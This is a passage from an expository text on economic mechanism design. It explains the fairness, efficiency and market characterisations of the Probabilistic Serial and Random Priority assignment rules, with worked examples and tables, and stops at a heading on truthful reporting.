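With several items per agent and additive values, the maximum ratio for RP remains √2 if the organiser draws a new order for every round. Connor and colleagues show that it rises to between 1.5 and 1.707 if the same random order applies in every round. PS remains envy-free before the draw in this setting, because the proof above works for any number of items.

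### Ordinal fairness

Sd-envy-freeness alone does not single out PS. If one agent prefers a to b and the other prefers b to a, giving both agents an even chance of each item is sd-envy-free, although both would be better off getting their favourite for certain.

Hashimoto and colleagues found a single fairness condition that rules this out. Write F_i(x) for agent i's chance of getting item x or something that i likes better. A random assignment is *ordinally fair* if, whenever agent i has a positive chance of getting x,

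F_i(x) ≤ F_j(x) for every other agent j

In other words, an agent may have a share of an item only if no other agent has a lower chance of getting that item or something they like better. Giving the two agents even chances violates this condition. The agent who prefers a has a share of b and an F(b) of 1, because both items count, while F(b) is only 1/2 for the agent who prefers b. RP also violates it in the worked example, where B has a share of b and F(b) is 5/6 for B but 4/6 for A.

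To see why PS is ordinally fair, suppose item x runs out at time T. An agent who ate some of x started on it only after every item they preferred had run out. They therefore ate only x or better items until T and only worse items afterwards, so their F(x) is exactly T. Every other agent could also have eaten x until T but ate items they preferred instead, so their F(x) is at least T.

Conversely, when there are as many items as agents, PS is the only ordinally fair rule. In any ordinally fair table, all agents with a share of x must have the same F(x), because none of them can have more than another. We call this common value π(x). No other agent can have an F(x) below π(x).

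Let a be the item with the lowest π. Every agent with a share of a must rank it first. If one of them preferred another item b to a, their F(a) would be greater than their F(b), since it would also include their share of a. But F(b) is at least π(b), which is at least π(a), so F(a) would be greater than π(a), a contradiction.

The agents who rank a first must therefore share all of it. Each gets π(a), so if there are m of them, each gets 1/m. No other item can be the favourite of more than m agents, because each of those agents must have at least 1/m of it. Item a is therefore one of the first to run out under PS, and the agents have the same shares of it as they would have eaten. Repeating the argument, each time with the item that has the next-lowest π, eventually reconstructs the whole table. The values of π are the times at which the items run out.

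The result defines PS without reference to eating. An organiser could justify a table to the participants by checking the condition, without explaining the algorithm.

If there are more items than agents, ordinal fairness alone does not identify PS. For example, a college could withhold its best rooms and run PS on the others, and the result would still be ordinally fair. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore add *non-wastefulness*, which requires that nobody have a chance of getting an item while part of an item they prefer remains unassigned. The two conditions together identify PS. *A characterization of the extended serial correspondence* (2015) shows that suitable versions of them also identify the assignments produced by Katta and Sethuraman's extension of PS to rankings with ties.

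### Efficiency, envy-freeness and invariance

Another way to identify PS starts from two more familiar properties, ordinal efficiency and sd-envy-freeness. These are not sufficient by themselves, as an example from Hashimoto and colleagues demonstrates. Agents 1 and 2 rank the items a, b, c, and agent 3 ranks them b, c, a. Both of the following assignments are ordinally efficient and sd-envy-free:

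| | PS: a | PS: b | PS: c | Alternative: a | Alternative: b | Alternative: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The alternative gives agent 3 only a 1/3 chance of b. Agent 3 envies nobody, since nobody has a better chance of b and agent 3 is certain to avoid a. But it seems odd that agents 1 and 2 should be as likely as agent 3 to get agent 3's favourite item, when each already has a 1/2 chance of their own favourite.

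The missing condition is *weak invariance*. If an agent changes only the part of their ranking below some item, and everyone else's ranking is fixed, their chance of getting that item must stay the same. PS satisfies this because the agent's lower choices have no effect until that item and all the ones they prefer to it are gone.

To see how the condition rules out the alternative, suppose agent 3 changes their ranking to b, a, c. All three agents now rank a and b above c, so sd-envy-freeness requires each to have the same chance of getting one of the two, which is 2/3. Ordinal efficiency requires agent 3's chance to come entirely from b. If agent 3 had some chance of a, agents 1 and 2 would have some chance of b, and agent 3 could trade with one of them so that both were better off. Agent 3 therefore has a 2/3 chance of b. The change affected only the ranking below b, so by weak invariance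 agent 3 must also have had a 2/3 chance of b before it. Agents 1 and 2 then share the remaining third of b equally, which is the PS outcome.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove the general theorem by constructing a longer sequence of such changes. PS is the only rule that is ordinally efficient, sd-envy-free and weakly invariant. RP is also weakly invariant, so the other two conditions exclude it.

Bogomolnaia and Heo had already proved a similar theorem in *Probabilistic assignment of objects* (2012). Their condition, bounded invariance, requires everyone's chance of getting the item to stay the same when one agent changes the lower part of their ranking. Weak invariance requires this only for the chance of the agent who makes the change. The later theorem is stronger because it assumes less, but Bogomolnaia and Heo's proof is shorter and simpler.

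If agents can choose to receive nothing, weak invariance can be replaced by a more practical condition: an agent who shortens their list of acceptable items keeps the same chance of getting each item still on it. This condition is useful because many organisers limit the length of lists, and people often leave out acceptable options even when there is no limit. Shortening a list is still risky, since the agent may end up with nothing.

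Heo's paper, also called *Probabilistic assignment of objects*, gives a description of this kind without sd-envy-freeness. It uses instead the guarantee that everyone does at least as well, by stochastic dominance, as with an equal share of every item. This replacement also requires consistency, a condition on what happens when some agents leave with their shares and the organiser applies the rule again to the rest.

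### Raising the lowest chances first

Bogomolnaia (2015), in *Random assignment*, describes PS differently, as a leximin rule. For each agent i and each number k, let t_i(k) be the agent's chance of getting one of their k best items. PS is the unique assignment that makes the lowest t_i(k) across all agents and all k as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on.

In the worked example, there are nine such numbers. From lowest to highest, they are:

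- PS: 1/2, 1/2, 3/4, 3/4, 3/4, 1, 1, 1, 1
- RP: 1/2, 1/2, 2/3, 5/6, 5/6, 1, 1, 1, 1

The first two numbers are the same, but the third is higher under PS. The next two numbers are higher under RP, but they do not count because the third number already decides the comparison. The definition also works when agents have ties in their rankings, in which case k counts groups of equally good items.

PS favours the worst-off in this sense, but the chances it protects don't directly measure how badly off anyone is. In the earlier example, agents 1 and 2 rank the items a, b, c and agent 3 ranks them b, c, a. PS gives agents 1 and 2 a 1/3 chance each of their last choice. The organiser could avoid last choices by giving c to agent 3 and tossing a coin to decide who gets a and who gets b. This solution ranks below PS under leximin because it gives agent 3 no chance of their first choice, and zero is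 lower than any of the chances that leximin compares under PS.

That would be the wrong priority for someone who mainly wants to prevent very bad outcomes. *Rawlsian Assignments* (2022) proposes a rule for this purpose. With preference data from housing cooperatives, the rule does better than PS for the families who fare worst.

### Why the lottery matters when agents get several items

When everyone gets one item, an organiser can do little about envy after the draw. Every outcome is EF1, since removing the envied item leaves nothing to envy. The choice of lottery matters more when people receive bundles.

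Suppose two agents both rank four items in the order w, x, y, z. PS gives each agent an even chance of every item. If the organiser tosses a separate coin for each item, there is a 1/8 chance that one agent gets all four. Tossing a single coin for all four items produces the same probabilities, but then one agent always gets everything.

Giving each agent two items is not enough to prevent large differences. A coin toss could decide who gets w and x and who gets y and z. Again each agent has an even chance of every item. But if w, x, y and z are worth 10, 9, 2 and 1, one agent gets 19 and the other gets 3. Even after we remove w from the better bundle, x is worth three times as much as the other bundle, so the outcome is not EF1.

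The lottery must therefore depend on when each agent ate each item, as well as how much. In this example, the agents share w and x during the first unit of time and y and z during the second. If each agent gets one item from each pair, neither can do much better than the other.

### One copy of each agent for each unit of time

Haris Aziz turned this idea into a general method, the PS-Lottery, in *Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness*. With n agents and m items, the organiser proceeds as follows:

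1. Let c be m/n, rounded up to a whole number. If there are fewer than cn items, add worthless dummy items that everyone ranks last.
2. Run PS for c units of time.
3. Split each agent into c copies. The first copy gets the shares that the agent ate between times 0 and 1, the second gets those eaten between times 1 and 2, and so on.
4. Use the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem to draw an assignment that gives each copy one item, chosen from those of which it has a share.
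5. Give each agent all the items that their copies received, and discard the dummies.

The theorem applies because each copy has exactly one unit in total and there are as many copies as items. An agent's chance of getting each item is the sum of its copies' chances, so it is the same as under PS.

Take the earlier example in which A ranks the items w, x, y, z and B ranks them w, y, x, z. The agents share w, then A eats x while B eats y, and finally they share z. Splitting the agents gives this table:

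| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first copy | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, second copy | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B, first copy | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B, second copy | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If A's first copy gets w, A's second copy must get x, and B's copies get y and z. If A's first copy gets x, A's second copy gets z, and B's copies get w and y. Each outcome has probability 1/2.

#### Why every outcome is EF1

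In any outcome of the draw, suppose agent A's copy number t receives an item g and agent B's copy number t + 1 receives an item h. A ate some of g before time t, and B ate some of h after time t, so h was still available when A was eating g. Since A always eats the best available item, A likes g at least as much as h.

A therefore likes the item their first copy received at least as much as the item B's second copy received, the item their second copy received at least as much as the item B's third copy received, and so on. Once we remove the item B's first copy received, every item left in B's bundle has a matching item in A's bundle that A likes at least as much, so A no longer envies B.

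The comparison uses only rankings, so the result holds for all additive utilities consistent with those rankings. It is also slightly stronger than EF1, because removing a single item from B's bundle, the same one for everyone, eliminates all envy of B.

The method is fast enough for moderate numbers of items. Its running time grows at most in proportion to (cn)⁴, and the lottery contains at most (cn)² different allocations. Participants who have the rankings and the final allocation can also check whether the allocation is EF1 for all utilities that fit the rankings. Choi (2026), in *Verification of Stochastic Dominance Envy-Freeness in Time Proportional to Input Size*, gives a procedure that does this in about nm steps, roughly the time it takes to read the rankings.

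### Combining fairness before and after the draw

Freeman and colleagues were the first to show that a lottery can always combine envy-freeness before the draw with EF1 afterwards. In their method, Recursive Probabilistic Serial, agents eat for one unit of time, a draw gives each of them one item, and the procedure repeats with the remaining items. Each round is envy-free before its draw, so the expected bundles are also envy-free. Every outcome is EF1 for the same reason as in the PS-Lottery, since each agent likes the item they get in one round at least as much as anything left for the next.

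However, restarting the procedure changes the probabilities. In the example with A and B, the first round may give w to A and y to B. Both then prefer x to z, so each has an even chance of x, although PS would give it to A for certain. If the first round instead gives x to A and w to B, each has an even chance of y. Overall, A has a 3/4 chance of x and a 1/4 chance of y, while B has a 1/4 chance of x and a 3/4 chance of y. Both would gain if A traded its chance of y for B's chance of x, so the procedure loses the ordinal efficiency of PS.

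Freeman, Shah and Vaish did not know whether a lottery over EF1 outcomes could always produce the original PS probabilities. The PS-Lottery always does this, and it is simpler than their method because it needs only one decomposition, at the end.

#### What no lottery can achieve

It would be better still if the outcomes were fully efficient for the agents' actual utilities. Freeman and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general if we require outcomes to be efficient even compared with allocations that split items. Their example has two agents and two items:

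| | Item g | Item h |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 3 |

For an outcome to be EF1, each agent must get one item. If agent 1 gets h and agent 2 gets g, their utilities are 2 and 1. This is inefficient by this standard, because giving agent 1 g and half of h, and agent 2 the other half of h, would leave agent 1 with 2 and raise agent 2 to 1.5. The only permitted outcome gives g to agent 1 and h to agent 2, so any lottery must choose it every time. Agent 1 then always gets 1, which is less than half of the 3 at which they value the two items together, so the lottery does not guarantee each agent even a proportional share in expectation.

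Efficiency before the draw implies this kind of efficiency afterwards, so it also conflicts with the other two requirements. The conflict arises because agent 2 cares more about h relative to g than agent 1 does. Giving h to agent 2 is therefore more efficient, but fairness requires that agent 1 have a reasonable chance of getting it.

*Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness* proves the related result that no rule can always combine sd-envy-freeness before the draw with EF1 and ordinary Pareto efficiency afterwards. Ordinary Pareto efficiency means comparing an outcome only with other assignments of whole items. To see why the combination is impossible, suppose there is one item a and three identical items b. Agent 1 values a at 3 and each b at 1, while agent 2 values a at 1.5 and each b at 1. Both like a best, so sd-envy-freeness requires each to get it with probability 1/2.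 When agent 2 gets a, EF1 requires agent 1 to have at least two of the b items. Both agents would then gain if agent 1 swapped two b items for a, so the outcome is not Pareto efficient.

The two impossibility results don't settle whether ordinary Pareto efficiency and EF1 after the draw are compatible with envy-freeness in expectation, which is less demanding than sd-envy-freeness. Freeman, Shah and Vaish left this question open. Deciding whether a given table of probabilities can come from a lottery over outcomes that are both EF1 and Pareto efficient is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case.

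The conflict disappears if each agent either wants an item or has no use for it. In that case, a version of the PS-Lottery in which agents never eat items they do not want is efficient and envy-free before the draw, and all its outcomes are efficient and EF1.

#### Giving up EF1 for efficiency

An organiser who knows the agents' utilities can get efficiency before the draw by accepting a weaker guarantee after it. Freeman and colleagues choose the probabilities that maximise the product of the agents' expected utilities, an approach known as maximum Nash welfare. In expectation, the result is efficient and free of envy between groups as well as individuals. For example, no group would prefer to take over the shares of another group of the same size and divide them among its own members.

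They then construct a lottery in which every outcome satisfies two approximate guarantees. Each agent gets at least a proportional share of the total value, or would with one more item. Any envy would disappear if we added one item to the envious agent's bundle and removed one from the envied agent's.

The two-item example shows what the organiser gives up. The product is highest when agent 1 gets g for certain and has a 1/4 chance of h. Before the draw, agent 1's expected utility is 1.5, the same as under PS, and agent 2's is 2.25 instead of 2. But in a quarter of cases agent 1 gets both items and agent 2 gets nothing, which PS-Lottery never allows.

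#### Stronger guarantees after the draw

EF1 can leave substantial envy, because the item we remove may be the only valuable one. A stricter standard, EFX, requires envy to disappear whichever item we remove from the envied bundle. *Breaking the Envy Cycle* shows that neither PS-Lottery nor the recursive method guarantees any approximation to EFX. In the example with A and B, suppose A values w at 10 and the other items at almost nothing. Half the time, B gets w and y, and removing y barely reduces A's envy.

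Some progress is possible if we relax the guarantee before the draw. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings* (2025) reports that a lottery can give every agent at least half the utility they would expect from any other agent's random bundle, while every outcome is EF1 and satisfies EFX to within a factor of two. If each agent assigns only two different values to the items, a lottery can be envy-free in expectation, with every outcome efficient and EFX.

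When the items are chores that nobody wants, PS is still sd-envy-free, since agents "eat" the least unpleasant chores first and the proof is the same. After the draw, however, some agents may have to do an extra chore in the last round, and PS-Lottery guarantees only that removing two chores from an agent's bundle eliminates their envy. Freeman and colleagues restore the one-item guarantee with a simple change to their recursive method. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Mixed Goods and Chores* (2026) studies the harder case of dividing goods and chores together.

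## Theorems on efficiency

RP causes envy in the three-agent worked example, but its assignment there is ordinally efficient. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez note in *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments* that ex post efficiency guarantees ordinal efficiency when there are at most three agents. With four agents the guarantee fails, and RP can leave everyone worse off than PS does.

### Waste under random priority

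Bogomolnaia and Moulin found an example in which agents 1 and 2 rank the items a, b, c, d, while agents 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c. The two rules give these chances:

| | RP: a | RP: b | RP: c | RP: d | PS: a | PS: b | PS: c | PS: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Agents 3 and 4 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

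PS raises each agent's chance of their first choice from 5/12 to 1/2. Their chance of getting one of their two best items stays at 1/2, and their chance of avoiding their last choice rises from 11/12 to 1. All four agents therefore prefer PS, whatever their utilities.

The waste under RP comes from one third of the orders, those in which the first two agents to choose have the same ranking. If agent 2 chooses first and agent 1 second, agent 2 takes a and agent 1 settles for b. If agent 4 chooses first and agent 3 second, agent 4 takes b and agent 3 settles for a. In each case, no trade after the draw would benefit everyone involved. In the first case, for instance, agent 1 would rather have a, but agent 2 has it and will not give it up.

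Before the draw, however, agent 1 has a 1/12 chance of b and agent 3 has a 1/12 chance of a, and both would be better off if they traded these chances. Agents 2 and 4 can make the same trade, and the agents can trade their chances of c and d similarly. These trades produce the PS table.

Ex post efficiency rules out improvements within a single outcome, but this trade exchanges an item in one outcome for an item in another. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez use the same rankings to show how little the efficiency of the separate outcomes can mean. Suppose agents 1 and 4 each have an even chance of a or c, and agents 2 and 3 each have an even chance of b or d. Listing the items in the order of the agents who get them, the organiser can produce these chances in two ways:

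- A coin toss between (a, b, d, c) and (c, d, b, a). Both outcomes are Pareto efficient.
- A coin toss between (a, d, b, c) and (c, b, d, a). Both outcomes are inefficient, because agents 2 and 4 would gladly swap items in either one.

Each agent's chance of getting any given item is the same in both lotteries, so no agent has a reason to prefer one lottery to the other. The first lottery is therefore as wasteful as the second, even though all its outcomes are efficient.

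An organiser could avoid the waste by drawing from fewer orders. Harless and Phan proved in 2022 that the result is always ordinally efficient if the organiser shuffles only three consecutive agents and fixes everyone else's position. They also proved that adding any other order to this set removes the guarantee. In a large group, this restriction sacrifices nearly all the fairness that was the reason for a lottery. How much the waste under RP matters in practice also depends on the size of the market, because the waste can shrink as the number of places of each kind grows.

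### A test for ordinal efficiency

Bogomolnaia and Moulin found a test for ordinal efficiency that is much simpler than comparing a random assignment with every other one, as the definition requires. In their test, an arrow goes from item x to item y if some agent has a positive chance of receiving x but prefers y. The random assignment is ordinally efficient if and only if the arrows form no cycle.

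In the four-agent example, RP fails the test. Agent 1 has a chance of b but prefers a, and agent 3 has a chance of a but prefers b, so there are arrows in both directions between a and b. There is another cycle between c and d.

A cycle means waste. For each arrow, choose an agent who has a chance of the first item and prefers the second. Let each chosen agent exchange the same small amount of probability of the first item for probability of the second, with the amount small enough that nobody gives up more than they have. Every item in the cycle gains as much as it loses, so the column totals stay the same, and each agent involved has moved some probability to an item they like better.

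The other half of the proof starts from a table that is not ordinally efficient and finds a cycle. Suppose a different table is at least as good for everyone by stochastic dominance. Some agent must have a smaller share of some item x in the new table. This agent must also have a larger share of some item y that they prefer to x, since otherwise their chance of getting x or better would have fallen. But the total amount of y is fixed, so another agent must have a smaller share of y. That agent must have a larger share of something they prefer to y, and the argument repeats. Since the number of items is finite, an item eventually comes up again and completes a cycle.

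The test depends only on which entries of the table are positive. An organiser can therefore change the shares in an ordinally efficient table without creating waste, as long as nobody gains a chance of an item they had no chance of before.

When some places can remain empty, a table without cycles may still be wasteful, because an agent can gain by moving to a spare place without anyone moving in the other direction. Efficiency then also requires the table to be non-wasteful. Bojko shows that minimum quotas require an even stronger condition, which excludes what he calls wasteful chains.

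The cycle test does not show how much waste there is. Athanassoglou (2010), in *Ordinal efficiency under the lens of duality theory*, measures it with a linear program. For each agent and each k, the program takes the agent's chance of getting one of their k best items, and it finds the largest total increase in these chances that does not lower any of them. In the four-agent example, the increase for RP is 2/3, or 1/6 of a place in the ranking per agent, since agents get their 2.17th choice on average under RP and their second under PS. If three agents have the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, the increase for giving everyone an equal chance of every item is 3, or one place per agent. The program also produces an ordinally efficient table that is at least as good for everyone as the original, so an organiser could use it to repair a wasteful table.

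### Why simultaneous eating creates no waste

PS passes the cycle test because of the order in which the items run out. Suppose an agent has a share of x but prefers y. The agent always eats their favorite remaining item, so y ran out before they ate any x, and therefore before x ran out.

Every arrow therefore leads to an item that ran out earlier. If the arrows formed a cycle, each item on it would have run out before itself, which is impossible. So there is no cycle, and PS is ordinally efficient.

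The argument does not depend on eating speeds, so the resulting assignment is ordinally efficient even if some agents eat faster than others. Equal speeds are necessary only for fairness.

For the converse, we can construct eating speeds that produce any given ordinally efficient table. Since there are no cycles, we can list the items so that every arrow leads to an item earlier in the list. We divide the time from 0 to 1 into n equal periods, one for each item. During an item's period, only the agents with a share of it in the table eat, at speeds proportional to their shares. Anything these agents prefer comes earlier in the list and is already gone, so they are eating their best remaining item, as the rules require. At the end, every agent has the shares in the table.

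For example, the RP table for the three-agent worked example is ordinally efficient, so some set of speeds must produce it. In the first period, A and C eat a at equal speeds while B waits. In the second, B eats b five times as fast as A, so A gets 1/6 of b and B gets 5/6, as under RP. In the third, A, B and C eat c at speeds in the ratio 2 : 1 : 3.

### Dominated sets of assignments

The cycle test applies to the table of probabilities. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez asked what a wasteful table implies about the outcomes of a lottery that produces it. In the coin-toss example, a different lottery over inefficient outcomes produces the same table. But they found a wasteful table that only one lottery can produce, and all of that lottery's outcomes are Pareto efficient.

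In this example there are five agents and two equally likely outcomes:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | a | e | c | d | b |
| Second outcome | c | b | e | a | d |

Agent 1 prefers c to a, agent 2 prefers a to b, and agent 3 prefers b to c. All three would gain if agent 1 gave a to agent 2, agent 2 gave b to agent 3, and agent 3 gave c to agent 1. But they can't make this trade within either outcome, because agents 1 and 3 have a and c in the first outcome, while agent 2 has b in the second.

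Suppose we make the trade anyway. Agents 1 and 3 now get c and b in the first outcome, and agent 2 gets a in the second:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | c | e | b | d | b |
| Second outcome | c | a | e | a | d |

Neither outcome is possible, since the first gives b to two agents and the second gives a to two agents. But across the two outcomes, each item appears twice, as it should. If agents 2 and 3 each swap their item in the first outcome with their item in the second, the outcomes become (c, a, e, d, b) and (c, e, b, a, d). Both are possible, and every agent has the same chances as in the table above.

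Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez call a set of assignments dominated if each assignment can be replaced with one that is at least as good for everyone, with at least one replacement better for somebody. Individual replacements may use an item too often, as long as they can be rearranged into the same number of feasible assignments without changing the collection of items that each agent gets across them. A random assignment is ordinally efficient if and only if no set of assignments in a lottery that produces it is dominated. This is true for any such lottery, so checking one is enough.

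A set containing a single assignment is dominated exactly when that assignment is Pareto inefficient. By the theorem, ordinal efficiency is therefore Pareto efficiency applied to sets of assignments.

### Improvements that rankings do not reveal

Hylland and Zeckhauser's example showed that an equal split can be ordinally efficient and still leave everyone worse off than another assignment would. PS produces this split whenever all the agents have the same ranking. Suppose three agents all rank the items a, b, c, with these utilities:

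| | a | b | c | Expected utility under PS | Expected utility under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The alternative is again to give b to one agent, here agent 1, and assign a and c to the other two by coin toss. All three agents have higher expected utility than under PS, so PS is not ex ante Pareto efficient for these utilities.

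The improvement consists of two trades. Agent 1 gives agent 2 a 1/6 chance of a and a 1/6 chance of c in return for a 1/3 chance of b, and makes the same trade with agent 3. Agent 1 gains because they value b more than an even chance of a or c, and agents 2 and 3 gain because they value it less.

Random priority (RP) produces the same equal split and therefore the same loss, as does any other rule that uses only rankings and treats equals equally. The loss can be severe in larger groups, where the best achievable bounds depend on how we measure welfare.

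*Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* argues that ordinal efficiency is too weak a standard for this reason. It proposes *unambiguous efficiency*, which requires a random assignment to be ex ante Pareto efficient for all utilities consistent with the agents' rankings. Under this standard, no two agents can both have a chance of getting the same three items. If they rank two of the three differently, they can trade chances of those two. If they rank all three alike, one may value the middle item more highly than the other, and they can then make the kind of trade that agent 1 made.

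PS sometimes meets this higher standard. In the four-agent example, every agent's two favourite items are a and b, and PS gives each agent their first choice with probability 1/2 and their third choice otherwise. Under any other table, either some agent's chance of getting a or b is below 1/2, or everyone's is still 1/2. An agent whose chance is below 1/2 is worse off whatever their utilities, because PS never gave them their second or last choice. If everyone's chance is still 1/2, nobody can have a higher chance of their first choice or a lower chance of their last, so any agent whose chances change is worse off. PS is therefore efficient here for all utilities that fit the rankings, while RP is not efficient for any.

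PS fails the higher standard of unambiguous efficiency whenever three or more agents have the same ranking and share three items. This is probably common, since people's rankings often resemble one another. But the standard is very demanding for any fair rule, because equal treatment of equals requires an equal split among three agents with identical rankings, and that split is not unambiguously efficient.

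### McLennan's theorem

McLennan (2002), in *Ordinal efficiency and the polyhedral separating hyperplane theorem*, proved that every ordinally efficient random assignment maximises the sum of expected utilities for some utilities consistent with the agents' rankings. When the sum is at its maximum, nobody can gain without someone else losing, so the assignment is ex ante Pareto efficient for those utilities. It may still be inefficient for the agents' actual utilities.

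McLennan's proof is geometric. Later authors found simpler ones, and a short argument is possible using the eating procedure. Let v(x) be the time left on the clock when item x runs out. In the worked example, a runs out at time 1/2, b at 3/4 and c at 1, so v(a) = 1/2, v(b) = 1/4 and v(c) = 0. We now choose utilities according to two rules:

- An agent who has a chance of item x values it at exactly v(x).
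- An agent who has no chance of item x values it at v(x) or less.

These rules are always compatible with the rankings. If an agent has a chance of x but prefers y, then y ran out earlier, so v(y) is greater than v(x). We can therefore give y a higher utility than x without exceeding v(y). If the agent ranks an item below everything they have a chance of, we can make its utility as low as necessary.

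In the worked example, A could value a, b and c at 1/2, 1/4 and 0. B could value b, a and c at 1/4, 1/8 and 0, and C could value a, c and b at 1/2, 0 and −1/8. No assignment can yield more than v(x) in utility from item x, so total utility is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 0 = 3/4. PS reaches this maximum because it gives each item x only to agents who value it at v(x).

The theorem's guarantee can be quite narrow. When three agents all rank a, b, c, PS gives each a one-third chance of each item, and the construction gives all three the same utilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Total utility is then 1 under every assignment, so the equal split is efficient only in the sense that no other assignment gives a higher total. If each agent instead values a at 1 and c at 0, any two agents who value b differently can make a trade that benefits both.

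#### What the organiser knows

Carroll (2010), in *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences*, interprets McLennan's result in terms of an organiser who knows the agents' rankings but not their utilities. If no other lottery is certain to be an improvement, the existing lottery "may in fact be Pareto efficient". Carroll proved that this also holds for many other kinds of partial knowledge. For example, the organiser might know only each agent's top few choices, or might know the rankings and also how the agents chose between some lotteries. The main technical condition is that each agent's set of plausible utility functions is convex, so that any average of two plausible functions is also plausible.

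A little extra information can reveal an improvement. In the example with three identical rankings, the organiser could ask each agent whether they would rather have b for certain or a coin toss between a and c. Agent 1 would choose b and the others would choose the coin toss. The organiser would then know that the alternative assignment is better for everyone, without asking for exact utilities. However, agents may have reason to answer such questions untruthfully.

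#### Comparing ordinally efficient assignments

Doğan, Doğan and Yıldız (2014), in *A New Ex-Ante Efficiency Criterion and Implications for the Probabilistic Serial Mechanism*, use McLennan's theorem to compare ordinally efficient assignments. They prefer one assignment to another if it maximises total utility at every utility profile where the other does, and at some further profiles. With strict rankings, this happens exactly when the agent-item pairs with positive probability in the preferred assignment are a proper subset of those in the other.

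By this criterion, PS is always at least as good as RP, because RP gives every Pareto efficient assignment some chance of being the outcome and so has as many positive entries as possible. But another sd-envy-free assignment can be better than PS. Suppose that B in the worked example ranks c above a, which makes no difference to the PS table:

| | PS: a | PS: b | PS: c | Alternative: a | Alternative: b | Alternative: c |
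|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The alternative ranks higher by the criterion because A no longer has a chance of getting c. But it is worse for B, whose chance of getting their first choice falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The criterion measures only the range of utilities for which an assignment is efficient, not how likely those utilities are or who gains and loses. Taken to its conclusion, it ranks definite assignments above all lotteries, so it is useful mainly for choosing between assignments that are already fair.

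### Eating speeds as budgets

The eating procedure is equivalent to a market that Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025) describe in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*. Every item has a fixed price, and each agent gets a random budget of artificial tokens. Agents buy the best item they can afford, and unspent tokens are worthless. Expected demand for each item must equal its supply, except that an item with a price of zero may be left over.

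To translate PS into this market, set the price of each item equal to the time left on the clock when it runs out, and draw every agent's budget uniformly between 0 and 1. In the worked example, the prices of a, b and c are 1/2, 1/4 and 0:

| | Budget below 1/4 | Budget from 1/4 to 1/2 | Budget of 1/2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buys | c | b | a |
| B buys | c | b | b |
| C buys | c | c | a |

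The three ranges have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the agents have the same chances as under PS. The organiser has to draw the budgets jointly, because A and C would both want item a if both had large budgets. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that a suitable joint draw exists.

An agent's eating speed at any moment is the probability density of their budget at the corresponding price, so someone who eats quickly at the beginning is more likely to have a large budget. Under PS, all agents eat at the same speed, so their budgets have the same distribution. PS is therefore envy-free, because all agents also face the same prices and each always buys their favourite among the items they can afford.

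Nguyen and colleagues proved that a random assignment is ordinally efficient if and only if some prices and random budgets produce it. When each agent gets one item, it is easy to see why such an assignment passes the cycle test. An agent who buys x but prefers y must be unable to afford y, so y costs more than x. Every arrow therefore leads to a more expensive item, so the arrows cannot form a cycle.

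RP does not fit this description in the four-agent example. When agent 1 chooses b because a is taken, a must cost more than b, but when agent 3 chooses a because b is taken, b must cost more than a. Each order of choosing has suitable prices, but no single list works for all orders. Combe, Nora and Tercieux (2024), in *Dynamic assignment without money*, found a similar connection for large markets in which people need a new item at each date. Under certain conditions, the rules that are both ordinally efficient and truthful are those with artificial prices and randomly drawn budgets.

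Prices also describe some efficient assignments of bundles that eating cannot produce. Suppose two agents both like the bundle ab best, but agent 1 prefers a to b and agent 2 prefers b to a. Giving a to agent 1 and b to agent 2 is ordinally efficient. But if the agents eat bundles, both start with ab whatever their speeds, so each has some chance of getting both items. A market can produce the efficient assignment by charging 1 for each item and giving each agent a budget of exactly 1.

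The disadvantage is that a draw may require more items than the organiser has. Nguyen and colleagues show that if no bundle contains more than k items, a draw may require up to k − 1 extra copies of an item. In the earlier example with three agents who want ab, bc and ac, the organiser could use one extra copy of each item and toss a coin to decide whether all three agents get their pairs or all get nothing. An organiser without spare copies can hold back some of the supply in advance, which is easier for a course with 100 places than for a single room.

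The market also helps explain why PS is not ex ante efficient. When three agents all rank a, b, c, the prices are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and each agent buys each item with probability 1/3, spending 1/3 of a token on average. Agent 1 would gladly buy b every time at its price of 1/3, but cannot save tokens from a large budget for when the budget is small. In the Hylland–Zeckhauser market, with the same prices and a fixed budget of 1/3, agent 1 would buy b for certain, and the result would be the alternative assignment that all three agents prefer to PS.

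## Theorems on truthful reporting

The theorems on fairness and efficiency assume that agents report their true rankings. Under PS, however, an agent can sometimes get a better lottery by reporting a false ranking. The resulting assignment may then be efficient for the reported rankings but not for the true ones.

### A lie that pays

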